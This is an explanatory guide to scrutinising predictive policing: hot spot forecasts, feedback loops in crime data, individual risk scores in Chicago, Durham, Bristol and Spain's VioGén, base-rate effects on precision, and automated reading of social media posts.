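Comparing a forecast with a simple map of last year's incidents is more useful than comparing it with random patrols, because police forces don't choose patrol areas at random. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) made this kind of comparison before a field experiment in Pittsburgh. It used five years of police records, containing 206,150 incidents, to test how well ten models forecast violent crime one week ahead. Akpinar and colleagues report that a simple moving average of past crimes in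 each map square captured more crime on average than the other models, including the type PredPol used.

Mohler and colleagues compared their algorithm with crime analysts. In Kent, England, the algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 squares per shift on 58 days in early 2013, and patrol officers received neither set. This kind of silent test matters because a patrol may prevent the crime that would have proved the forecast right. In Los Angeles, where officers did receive one set of squares each day, the researchers scored each method only on days when patrols were using the other method's map. Across the silent tests, the algorithm's squares contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' squares.

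That is good evidence that the algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts, but a simple spreadsheet ranking of past incidents might have done so too. Any force can test this by having an analyst rank the squares by last year's incidents, take as many as the software marks, and count how many of the following month's crimes fell in each set. If the software does little better, the force could use the simple map, which is cheaper and can be checked by a sergeant by hand.

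### What people who know the area can add

Local knowledge can suggest a cause for a cluster of crimes, such as a closed youth club or a shop that buys stolen tools. It can also show that the cluster partly reflects how people record crime. A hospital may look like a hot spot for assault because officers enter the address where they took the victim's statement. Shoplifting may seem to double after a supermarket hires a guard who reports everything. If 40 people lost their phones at a music festival last weekend, the software may raise the predicted risk in that park for days after the crowd has gone home.

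The reviewer should still ask for something that can be checked, like a date or a case number, because a claim like "everyone knows it's the hostel" may be only confirmation bias.

Analysts already change forecasts before patrol officers see them. In the Swiss police station described earlier, an officer rejected a burglary alert because the case file pointed to relationship trouble. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva found more extensive changes in a 31-month study of a Dutch force. Its intelligence officers had to explain a machine learning system's forecasts to police managers but could not find out how the system produced them. At first they passed the forecasts on, later they began to interpret them, and eventually they replaced the forecasts with their own judgments.

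The Dutch officers may have improved the plans. But if burglary had then fallen, nobody could have known whether to credit the software or the officers unless someone had kept the original forecasts. The force could also have been paying for forecasts its staff had stopped using.

Ajay Sandhu and Peter Fussey studied British police organisations that were designing and testing forecasting software. They found that many patrol officers were sceptical of the forecasts because they knew about errors and biases in the data, and a few were reluctant to use the forecasts. In a large American police department, Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin saw officers dragging their feet and obscuring data about their own work. Officers feared that the technology would devalue their skills and help managers watch them. A sergeant therefore cannot assume that an officer who ignored a forecast had a reason to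 think it was wrong.

### What officers will do there

PredPol advised officers to spend about six minutes an hour in a square marked by its forecast. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, officers visited the squares between calls and patrolled as they normally would. Commanders in the Los Angeles trials told officers to "get in the box" and police what they saw. Such instructions leave officers to decide most of what they do there, and they might talk to shopkeepers or search teenagers. The reviewer should ask what officers plan to do in the square before approving the patrol, because a high burglary rate there is no reason to suspect any particular person walking through it.

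The reviewer also needs evidence that the planned activity works, which a good hit rate does not provide. Suppose software marks 20 squares where two burglaries would normally happen. If patrols prevent one, their success halves the number of hits. If officers sit in their cars and both burglaries happen, the forecast was accurate but the patrols achieved nothing. A force can measure accuracy with a silent test, but to measure crime reduction it has to compare crime levels with and without the patrols, or with patrols that use a different map.

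Los Angeles ran the best-known trial, in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and an analyst drew separate maps, and a random draw decided which one officers would receive. Officers and commanders did not know there were two kinds of map. Mohler and colleagues estimated that, over 510 days, patrols using the algorithm's map reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by an average of 7.4%. The estimated reduction for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

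CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's collection of programme evaluations, presents the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with patrols that used the analysts' maps. Two of the trial's researchers later made a weaker claim in Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They put the reductions for an average amount of patrol time at 7.4% with the algorithm's map and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm's map had worked better.

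The estimates also depend on how crime varied with the time officers spent in the squares, but the draw assigned maps rather than patrol time. Officers have more time to patrol the squares on quiet days, which could make patrols look more effective than they were, although this should affect both kinds of map. Akpinar and colleagues also describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol, which is a reason for other researchers to try to replicate the result.

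A 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, was less encouraging. Police used a statistical model that estimated risk in squares 400 feet across from past crimes, recent juvenile arrests and the number of residents on probation or parole. The research organisation RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell in the targeted places compared with the control areas, but it also found that police had not carried out the plan consistently and that the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The trial therefore does not prove that forecasting failed, though a force that cannot carry out its plan during a trial may not do better afterwards.

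In Philadelphia, researchers tested different responses to the same kind of forecast. Some districts only told officers which squares were forecast to have crime, some sent an unmarked car, some sent a marked car, and others carried on as usual. Only the marked cars seemed to help. Property crime was about 31% below the expected level during those patrols and 40% below it in the following eight hours. But the squares were so small, and crimes in them so rare, that the differences could have been due to chance. The researchers thought the reductions were probably too small to affect property crime across a district. If the difference between marked and unmarked cars was real, it came from how police used the forecast, since the software was the same.

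Pittsburgh had the strongest results. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, with no evidence that it moved to nearby areas. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so the patrols probably worked mainly because people could see them. The researchers used a neural network to find the temporary hot spots but only a moving average for the chronic ones.

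Jabri used the change in the "All Crimes" map to estimate the effect of PredPol patrols without a randomised trial. After November 2019, the software kept calculating the old map in the background, but officers no longer received it. Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with squares that the old map marked after they stopped receiving it. Patrols prevented about three serious crimes for every 1,000 marked squares, with no sign that crime moved to the surrounding squares.

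Together, these studies support visible patrols in places with a lot of crime. They give much weaker support for buying complicated software to choose those places, since Pittsburgh reduced crime by choosing them with a moving average, and Los Angeles could not show that its algorithm prevented more crime than an analyst did.

### What record the visit will create

Northside and Southside still have 100 thefts each, and victims report 60 in Northside and 30 in Southside. If patrols also discover 15 thefts that nobody had reported, the data the software receives depends on where the patrols went.

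| Situation | Northside | Southside | Northside's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual thefts | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Thefts reported by victims | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| After patrols in proportion to reports find 15 more | 70 | 35 | 67% |
| After patrols only in Northside find 15 more | 75 | 30 | 71% |
| Victims' reports divided by the reporting rate | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Proportional patrols preserve the false two-to-one ratio, however long they continue, so the new records match the forecast and can seem to confirm it. Sending every patrol to Northside makes the error worse. The analyst can still correct the figures, but she has to subtract the 15 discovered thefts first. If she divides all 75 recorded thefts by 0.6, she will get 125 thefts for Northside, when it had only 100.

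Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this kind of feedback in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared drug crime records from Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. Black residents would have had patrols sent to their neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups had similar estimated rates of drug use.

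In a further simulation, police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those crimes were added to the data. The forecasts became increasingly concentrated on places police already visited. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop would develop if patrols found more crime, but it doesn't estimate how much more they would find.

One criticism of Lum and Isaac's study is that people may not use drugs where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing, which makes home addresses a reasonable guide. HRDAG adds that the feedback result does not depend on those estimates. The study's focus on drug crime is a more serious limitation. PredPol said that it did not use drug offences or arrests in its forecasts, and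 The Markup noted that the study did not involve forecasts the company had actually issued. Lum and Isaac's result is therefore a strong reason not to forecast drug crime from police records, but weaker evidence about burglary.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically when a feedback loop will get out of control. They imagined an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day, someone draws a ball to decide which district an officer will visit, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes a visit to that district more likely the next day.

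If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of visits eventually settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour were there at the start. Nothing in the process moves it towards the correct 50%. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the officer will eventually go only to the second, even though the difference in crime is small.

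Reports from residents reduce this effect because they arrive whether or not police are present. Ensign and colleagues used estimated drug crime in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The area with more estimated crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it eventually received all of them when the data included only police discoveries. With residents' reports and police discoveries weighted equally, the researchers' formula gives that area about 60% of patrols at the same crime rates. But the formula assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. In Northside and Southside, the reports would themselves shift patrols the wrong way.

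The researchers also proposed a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in one district, they should randomly discard 90% of the crimes they discover there before updating the model, and 10% of those they discover in the other district. Two districts with equal crime then contribute equally to the next forecast. When they tried this in a simulation of PredPol, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct rates. The researchers warned that the correction might fail if reports or discoveries did not match actual crime.

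Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial, where the algorithm used crimes mostly reported by the public, on days with the algorithm's map and days with the analysts' maps. They found no significant difference in the racial mix of people arrested, and the total number of arrests in each division hardly changed. However, arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled with the algorithm's map, for example from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division. The algorithm's squares also contained more crime, and arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

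This is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially unequal than the analysts' maps did, but the comparison cannot reveal a bias that both maps shared. The number of arrests inside the squares was also small enough that the test could have missed a moderate difference. In Southwest, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at 6. The researchers acknowledged that they had no data on stops and searches and could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also did not study whether the forecasts changed over several years of use.

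In the jurisdiction that changed its map, Jabri found that PredPol patrols widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime, mainly because arrests of white people fell. Jabri found weaker evidence that the patrols led to more arrests of Black people in traffic incidents. Jabri also found that serious crime fell where officers patrolled, which would lower the next forecast for that square, while recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise. A force that included traffic offences in its forecasts could therefore keep sending officers back to places where they had made many stops.

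The most recent simulation, set in Baltimore, is *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026). It compared PredPol with two traditional hot spot maps, one using the past month's crimes and the other a year or more of records. The study simulated 300 days of patrols with real crime records, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents reported any crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and detected crimes went into the next day's forecast.

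Over the whole period, PredPol's patrols detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. PredPol also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they allowed for the amount of crime. But PredPol's distribution of police across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six settings. A force that tested PredPol for a few weeks might therefore choose it without ever learning that the long-term map would have become more accurate.

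When the researchers used only aggravated assaults, PredPol increasingly directed patrols to Black neighbourhoods. When they included all crimes, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. This contradicts the common assumption that such software always sends more police to Black areas, and a fairness test for one type of crime may not apply to another. But the simulation treated police records as a complete list of crimes and used the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, so it could not reproduce the problem in Northside and Southside. It also assumed that patrols never prevented a crime.

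Reviewers should check that each new record states how police learned of the crime. If a patrol sent to look for burglars records six cases of cannabis possession, an analyst can keep those cases out of the next forecast only if the records show that officers found them during that patrol. Stops where officers find no crime need the same label, because the names officers write down may later count towards somebody's risk score.

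## How to question a risk score attached to a person

A risk score may affect how police treat someone for years. Before acting on it, a reviewer should find out what event the score predicts, over what period, and whether the model learned from records of offending, arrest or victimisation. She should separate inputs that describe the person's conduct from those that describe their circumstances, such as housing or health. She also needs to know what has changed since police collected the data, and what the data never covered. Finally, she should ask what police will do because of the score and how the person can answer it.

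### Likely victims, treated as suspects

In 2013, Chicago's police department tested the Strategic Subject List, a list of people at high risk of gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built its model to estimate who was most likely to become a homicide victim. For each person with an arrest record, the first version counted how many of the people arrested with them had later become victims. It also counted victims who had been arrested with one of the person's fellow arrestees. Someone who had never hurt anybody could therefore score highly because of the people they had been arrested with.

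*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot. Police headquarters put 426 people on the list and sent it to district commanders with almost no guidance, so most districts had officers contact those people more often. The department was unwilling to choose people at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people who were not on the list but had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, past arrests and contact with police.

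Over the following year, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in the risk of being shot or killed, so the list did not appear to protect anyone. But police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting as people in the matched group. That ratio is based on only nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Police told the researchers that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting, which may explain the difference. Some of those arrests may have caught the right person, since victims and offenders are often the same people. Even so, the model had estimated who might die, so being on the list was weak evidence that someone had fired a gun.

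A reviewer should also ask how large the absolute risk is, because a relative rate alone can make a model seem more powerful than it is. Three of the 426 people on the list, or 0.7%, died in homicides during the year. That was about 233 times the rate for residents with no criminal record, but 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims were not on the list.

Later versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. According to the institute, 29% of the 400 highest scorers in an improved version became involved in gun violence within that time. Part of that improvement must come from counting more kinds of event over a longer period, and the figure comes from the model's developers. The figure also combines likely victims, who may need help moving to another area, with likely gunmen, who may need to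 be investigated.

### Conduct, circumstances and stale records

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two versions of the models. Their inputs included arrests for violence and weapons, which at least concern alleged conduct, and the number of times the person had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault. Being attacked could therefore raise a score that officers later read as a sign that the person was dangerous. One version also counted drug arrests and gang affiliation, which can itself be a police judgment. The models treated an arrest the same way whether the person was convicted, acquitted or never tried.

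Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. A driver arrested for speeding could have one, but a gunshot victim with no arrests could not, because the police database had no identification number for victims. Some commanders misunderstood who had scores. One estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police records listed 16.3% as confirmed members.

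The scores also went out of date. Nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score, and a man arrested for the first time had none. Even a new score used the person's age at their latest arrest, not their current age. Since younger people scored higher, someone last arrested at 19 was still scored as a 19-year-old three years later. An officer can catch much of this by checking when the model last ran and what has happened to the person since. Chicago ended the programme in November 2019.

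Durham Constabulary in northern England faced a different argument about the inputs to its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which it developed with the University of Cambridge. The tool was meant to help custody officers decide which suspects could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered support with problems such as addiction instead of prosecution. HART sorted suspects by the offences it predicted they would commit over the next two years. High risk meant a serious offence such as robbery or a sexual crime, moderate risk meant only less serious offences, and low risk meant none. Checkpoint was for people at moderate risk.

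Marion Oswald, Jamie Grace, Sheena Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes described the tool in 2018. Of its 34 inputs, 29 concerned the suspect's offending history. The others included age, sex and two measures based on the home postcode. All the records came from Durham's own systems, so the tool would not count an offence committed in Newcastle.

Critics objected to the postcode as a proxy for poverty. HART's developers replied that living in a particular postcode had no direct effect, since the model combined it with every other input. Many models combine inputs this way, and a suspect could still fail to qualify for Checkpoint because of his postcode. An analyst can find such cases by changing only the postcode and running the model again. In 2018 the force was planning to remove one of the two postcode measures, and it stopped using HART in 2020.

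### What Bristol's scores left out

Removing people's circumstances from a model can also do harm. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, by Wilding and Burgess, describes two models that Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police used to find children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. The article is a joint investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates. Liberty Investigates' parent organisation supports a legal case against the force, but much of the article's evidence comes from official documents.

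The models combined records from the police, the council and other public bodies. Persistent absence from school or concerns about mental health raised a child's score for sexual exploitation, while the model for criminal exploitation used rent arrears and free school meals. Researchers at Cardiff University warned in 2018 that variables like these could be proxies for poverty.

Rent arrears may be a sensible reason to offer a family help, but they are a poor reason to suspect a child. Gary Davies, a former police officer who led the project for the council, recalled that residents did not mind officials using their data to support them but did not want it used against them. The scores served both purposes. According to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, social workers used the models to decide which children to help first, and police used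 them to identify potential predators. Safeguarding staff in schools could also see the scores.

The police later wanted to score children across all five council areas in the region. Talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled, so the force ran the models on police records alone. Staff in Bristol then noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable no longer appeared in the results, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. The models no longer had school records, and a child may start missing school long before police hear about the person exploiting her. The council had stopped using both models by June 2023, after staff described them as "not fit for operational use".

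The fuller version may not have added much either. Davies said that social workers already knew most of what it produced. One employee used to check the details of each person on a list of 30 names, but largely gave up because it took so long. When the non-profit Social Finance reviewed the project, it could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police had a record of why they stopped using them.

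As a result, nobody can now work out which children the models missed or wrongly flagged. Davies believes the models did little harm because his staff neither understood nor valued the scores. If he is right, the council spent years maintaining scores that its staff ignored.

### Why most flags for a rare event are wrong

In the earlier invented example, 100 of 10,000 people will commit a serious assault in the coming year. A different model used by police flags 70 of those 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 who will not commit one. Although it wrongly flags only 5% of that second group, its precision is 70 ÷ 565 total flags, or 12%.

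A reviewer reads all 565 files. She clears 297 of the people who were wrongly flagged, perhaps because an arrest was a case of mistaken identity or the person has moved away from a violent household. She also clears 7 people who later commit an assault.

| | After the model | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who will commit an assault | 70 | 63 |
| Flagged people who will not | 495 | 198 |
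| Total flags | 565 | 261 |
| Precision | 12% | 24% |
| Future attackers without a flag | 30 | 37 |

This reviewer has removed 60% of the false flags and doubled the precision, but 198 of the remaining 261 flags, about three in four, are still wrong.

The cause is the low base rate. Before the model runs, the odds that a person in the group will commit an assault are 1 to 99. The model flags 70% of future attackers and 5% of everyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds by 14 (70 ÷ 5), to 14 to 99. The reviewer keeps 90% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 (90 ÷ 40), to 31.5 to 99, or about three to one against. For half the flags she keeps to be right, she would have to clear about 87% of the false flags while still keeping 90% of the true ones.

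The same model would have much higher precision in a group where assault was more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were going to commit an assault, it would correctly flag 700 and wrongly flag 450, a precision of 61%. A reviewer should therefore ask which group a vendor used to measure precision. A figure from people just released from prison after violent offences will not apply to everyone arrested in the past four years.

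Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is even easier to misread. If 100 of the 10,000 people are future attackers, the model correctly classifies 9,475 people, or 95%. As with the eviction predictions described earlier, predicting that nobody will attack gives a higher accuracy, in this case 99%.

Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) reports that the force's general model for reoffending had an accuracy of 99.2% and a precision of 75.5%, which is far better than the precision in the invented example. Its recall was 33.9%, which means it missed about two-thirds of the people who went on to reoffend. If these figures come from the same test, only about 1% of the people in it reoffended, and flagging nobody would have been 99.0% accurate.

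An analyst should also question the force's Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the correct and incorrect predictions into one number. The force reported 0.71 for this model, but its other results imply about 0.50, so the figures may not all come from the same test. For repeat violence by adults, the force reported a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 99.6%. These are suspiciously good results for a prediction of human behaviour, given how poorly 160 research teams did with far richer data in the Fragile Families Challenge. One possible explanation is that the inputs included something police recorded only after the new offence. The analyst would need to rule that out before anyone relied on the model.

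Wilding and Burgess gave the force's records for 13 models to Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. The precision of one model for predicting burglars stayed below 10% for more than three years. The force says it never deployed the burglary model. It still uses a reoffending model in its Offender Management App, which holds records on people the force may want to monitor.

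The force also compared the average scores of white people and people of colour, and reported no significant difference. Eticas did not consider this a proper test for discrimination. Two groups can have the same average score while one has many more people who were wrongly flagged, so the force needs to compare the errors in each group.

The precision a risk score needs depends on what police plan to do with it. At 24% precision, it may be reasonable to offer people a mentor or a visit from a support worker, which they can refuse. It would be unfair to search their homes, because about three in four were not going to commit the assault. The European Union goes further and bans some predictions of individual offending.

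The first action taken on a score may also lead to others. In Chicago, a high score could prompt a "custom notification", a programme meant to connect people at risk with social services. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that people who received one could face harsher charging decisions if police arrested them again. Officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, and some reached prosecutors. A reviewer who approved an offer of help could therefore have contributed to a harsher charge later.

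### When a low score is wrong

In the invented example, the reviewer cleared seven people who each went on to seriously assault someone. This kind of error is easier to see in Spain's VioGén system because it scores the women who need protection.

Officers ask about matters such as economic problems and whether the man has shown controlling behaviour. The current version also connects 11 court and prison databases, according to El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026). It now has four risk levels, having dropped the lowest, which meant no appreciable risk. El País' *Dos agresores reincidentes en los 13 asesinatos de 2026* (2026) counted 87,937 cases at low risk, 14,566 at medium, 933 at high and 25 at extreme. About 85% of the cases were therefore at the lowest level and under 1% in the top two.

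Officers can override the software and raise the risk level, as The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) explained. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* traces the 95% acceptance rate mentioned earlier to a 2014 study. Officials gave roughly the same figure in 2024, but that was before the current version of the software, so it may not describe what officers do now.

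In 2022, Spain's domestic violence risk assessment software rated Lobna Hemid, who lived in Madrid, as low risk. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), quoting a New York Times investigation, recounts that police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, went free the next day, and stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

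The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which republishes the Times investigation, reports on a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

The ratings may still be useful despite this, because so many women are in the lower levels. In a hypothetical group, 90,000 women have a low rating and 1,000 have a high one. In a year, partners kill 1 in 10,000 of the low-rated women and 1 in 500 of the high-rated women. The high-rated women are in 20 times as much danger, yet nine of the eleven women killed had a low rating. Protection may also have saved some of the high-rated women, which would make their rating look less accurate than it was.

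The same caution applies in Madrid, where four deaths are too few to judge how well the VioGén software ranks women by risk. In October 2026, the regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén after finding that four of the eight women killed there by partners or former partners in 2025 were in the system, all rated low risk. A regional minister declared that the algorithms do not work, according to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026). However, only 132 of the region's 12,851 active cases were rated high or extreme risk.

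The label "low" sounds safer than it is. According to Interior Ministry figures in the Times investigation, 14% of women rated low risk, or about one in seven, later reported further harm, as did 8% of those rated negligible risk. The real rates must be higher, because some women never report a second attack. An officer might ask more questions if the screen showed "one in seven" instead of only "low".

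The rating can also influence people who did not produce it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her former partner from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because police had estimated a low risk. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls. A judge given such a rating needs to know whether it covers danger to the children or only to their mother.

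Officers may know about a danger that the software does not measure. In January 2026, after a man killed a woman in Málaga province who had been rated at low risk, the official in charge of VioGén said that the ministry planned to add new risk factors. *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (La Voz de Galicia, 2026) lists them as attempted strangulation, digital abuse, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the ministry was still preparing the new protocol in December and expected the next government to introduce it. Until the new protocol is in use, an officer who hears that a man tried to strangle his partner should not assume that the score accounts for it.

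A higher rating does not guarantee safety. In April 2026, police in Córdoba rated a 64-year-old woman named Tulia at medium risk, and a judge ordered her former husband to stay 500 metres away. He killed her on the landing outside her home an hour before they were both due in court. She had turned down a police escort. An officer can act immediately on a fact such as a hearing date, for instance by offering the escort again that morning.

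Raising every rating would not help. Moving just 2% of Spain's low-risk cases up to high would nearly triple the number at that level, and Madrid says it already has about one protection officer for every 100 women. HART's developers faced a similar choice and set their model to overestimate risk more often than it underestimated it, because they thought missing a future serious offender was the worse error. As a result, suspects whom the tool wrongly rated high risk lost their chance of joining Checkpoint.

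More careful review cannot help women the police do not know about. According to El País, 1,054 of the 1,356 women killed by partners or former partners since 2003 had never filed a complaint. One of them, Mercedes, died in Cantabria in March 2026. The man arrested after her death had been in VioGén twice over violence against women, and police had made both cases inactive. The current version of VioGén alerts police to men who have abused several partners, which might prompt an officer to ask whether such a man is living with someone new.

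### When the officer cannot see where a flag came from

Officers sometimes act on a flag without knowing what it is based on. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that US Border Patrol units examine people's financial activity and other data, then pass information to local police, who stop those people on the road. These people are not suspects in any particular crime.

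The Montana Highway Patrol stopped Kyle Olson while he was driving across the state, and the officer told him that something was obstructing his number plate. A government document that Olson later received gave a different reason. A Border Patrol agent had found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and alerted the highway patrol, according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. A sergeant wrote that the agent had told him about a vehicle with signs of possible drug trafficking. So the sergeant knew who had sent the flag, but it is not clear whether he knew which transactions it was based on.

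404 Media calls this predictive policing, although the published details of Olson's case describe an agent going through records and do not mention an algorithm. Border Patrol does use an algorithm elsewhere. The Associated Press found that it flags vehicles by origin, destination and route, as PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025) reported.

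Police said they found cannabis in Olson's car, which he had brought from a job at a licensed farm in California. They charged him with possession and driving under the influence. In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the presenter suggested that many listeners would conclude that the method had worked. Joseph Cox, who wrote the 404 Media report, accepted this as a fair criticism but pointed to an innocent driver in Texas whose car officers had searched aggressively. Neither case can settle the argument, because calculating the method's precision requires a count of all the drivers police stopped because of a flag, including those who had nothing in their cars.

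*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026) describes another Texas driver, Schott, who sells oilfield supplies. Federal officials flagged him after he drove from Houston to a small town and back the next day. A local officer stopped him, claiming he had drifted out of his lane, but dashcam footage showed he had not. Schott sued, and a jury sided with him in 2026. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against this kind of surveillance. The case still shows how weak a travel pattern can be as evidence, because anyone who knew Schott's job could have explained the trip.

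An officer who receives a flag like this should ask the sender which crime it concerns, what facts it rests on, how old they are and whether anyone has looked for an innocent explanation. If the sender refuses to answer, the flag is worth no more than an anonymous tip, and the officer needs evidence of her own before searching anyone. American officers may be tempted to skip this step because the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that a stop for a genuine traffic offence is lawful even if the officer had another motive.

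The officer should also record the flag in her report. If she mentions only the number plate, her supervisor cannot review the real reason for the stop, and nobody can count how often such flags were wrong. Border Patrol says revealing its methods and data sources could compromise investigations and endanger agents. That may justify keeping the criteria from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to keep them from the officer who has to decide whether to search someone.

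### How the person can answer

A person can sometimes correct a mistake within minutes if they know what it is. Grace Knowles told Stanley that an officer pulled her over during a road trip in September 2025, first saying she had spent too long in the left lane. He doubted she had come from New Orleans, because the licence plate cameras had no record of her car there. She showed him a leaflet from a whiskey museum she had visited in the city, and he relaxed. By her account, which is the only one of the conversation, the officer treated a gap in his data as a sign that she was lying. If he had talked only about the left lane, she would have had no reason to show him the leaflet.

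With VioGén, the officer can read the answers back to the woman before submitting the form, then tell her the risk level and ask whether it fits what she has experienced. The officer has to be more careful with the man, who may attack his partner if he learns what she told the police. But the police can still let him correct his record if it includes the arrest of someone with the same name, since that reveals nothing she said.

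In Bristol, John Pegram, who leads a group that monitors the police, had great difficulty finding out whether he even had a risk score. In early 2024 he asked Avon and Somerset Police how it was using his data, and it refused to say. Months later, after he hired solicitors, the force confirmed that he was in the Offender Management App but gave no details. In 2025 it told him that he had no risk score because it had not linked him to any offence in the previous two years. He still does not know what else the app holds about him.

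## How to question a machine's reading of language, culture and communities

Forecasts of where crime will occur and most risk scores start from events that police have already categorized, such as burglaries or arrests. Posts, songs and friendships have no such labels until somebody assigns them. Software can label thousands of posts in minutes, but it usually lacks most of what the people involved know about them.

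### How a post becomes a signal

A 16-year-old might post a photograph of a friend who has just died in a shooting, with the words "they gon feel this". A text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, splits the sentence into words or parts of words and represents each one as a list of numbers. It combines the numbers into a score for a category such as aggression. If the score is above a threshold someone chose in advance, the program flags the post, and the analyst may see only a name, a date and the word "aggression".

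The boy might be promising revenge, or he might mean that everyone will feel the loss. The photograph and the funeral on Friday could help settle it, but the classifier had only the four words. A large language model, the kind of program behind Microsoft's Copilot, can use a photograph or a whole conversation if somebody supplies it. It can also explain its answer in fluent sentences, but it has no access to things his friends never wrote down.

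Pattern detection misses other kinds of meaning in similar ways. What looks like a threat may be a lyric, or a message the poster received and wants others to condemn. "Lovely to see the police here so quickly" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on the street. A rapper may perform in character and boast of things the rapper has never done. A number or street name may commemorate someone who died there, which only people who remember the death would recognise.

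### What local people saw in Chicago's posts

Desmond Patton, a social work researcher, has studied posts like these with computer scientists. They began with tweets by Gakirah Barnes, a self-identified gang member in Chicago who died in 2014, and by the people she talked to most. The researchers wanted to help outreach workers step in before grief turned into retaliation. For *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016), two young people from Chicago explained what the tweets meant before the researchers labelled them. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes hiring young people who had once been involved with gangs.

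*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) compared how local experts and outsiders read 1,851 tweets with pictures. Two trained social work students and two experts labelled each tweet for aggression, drug use and loss, which included grief over a death or a friend's imprisonment. The experts lived in the neighbourhoods the tweets came from and worked with violence prevention programmes.

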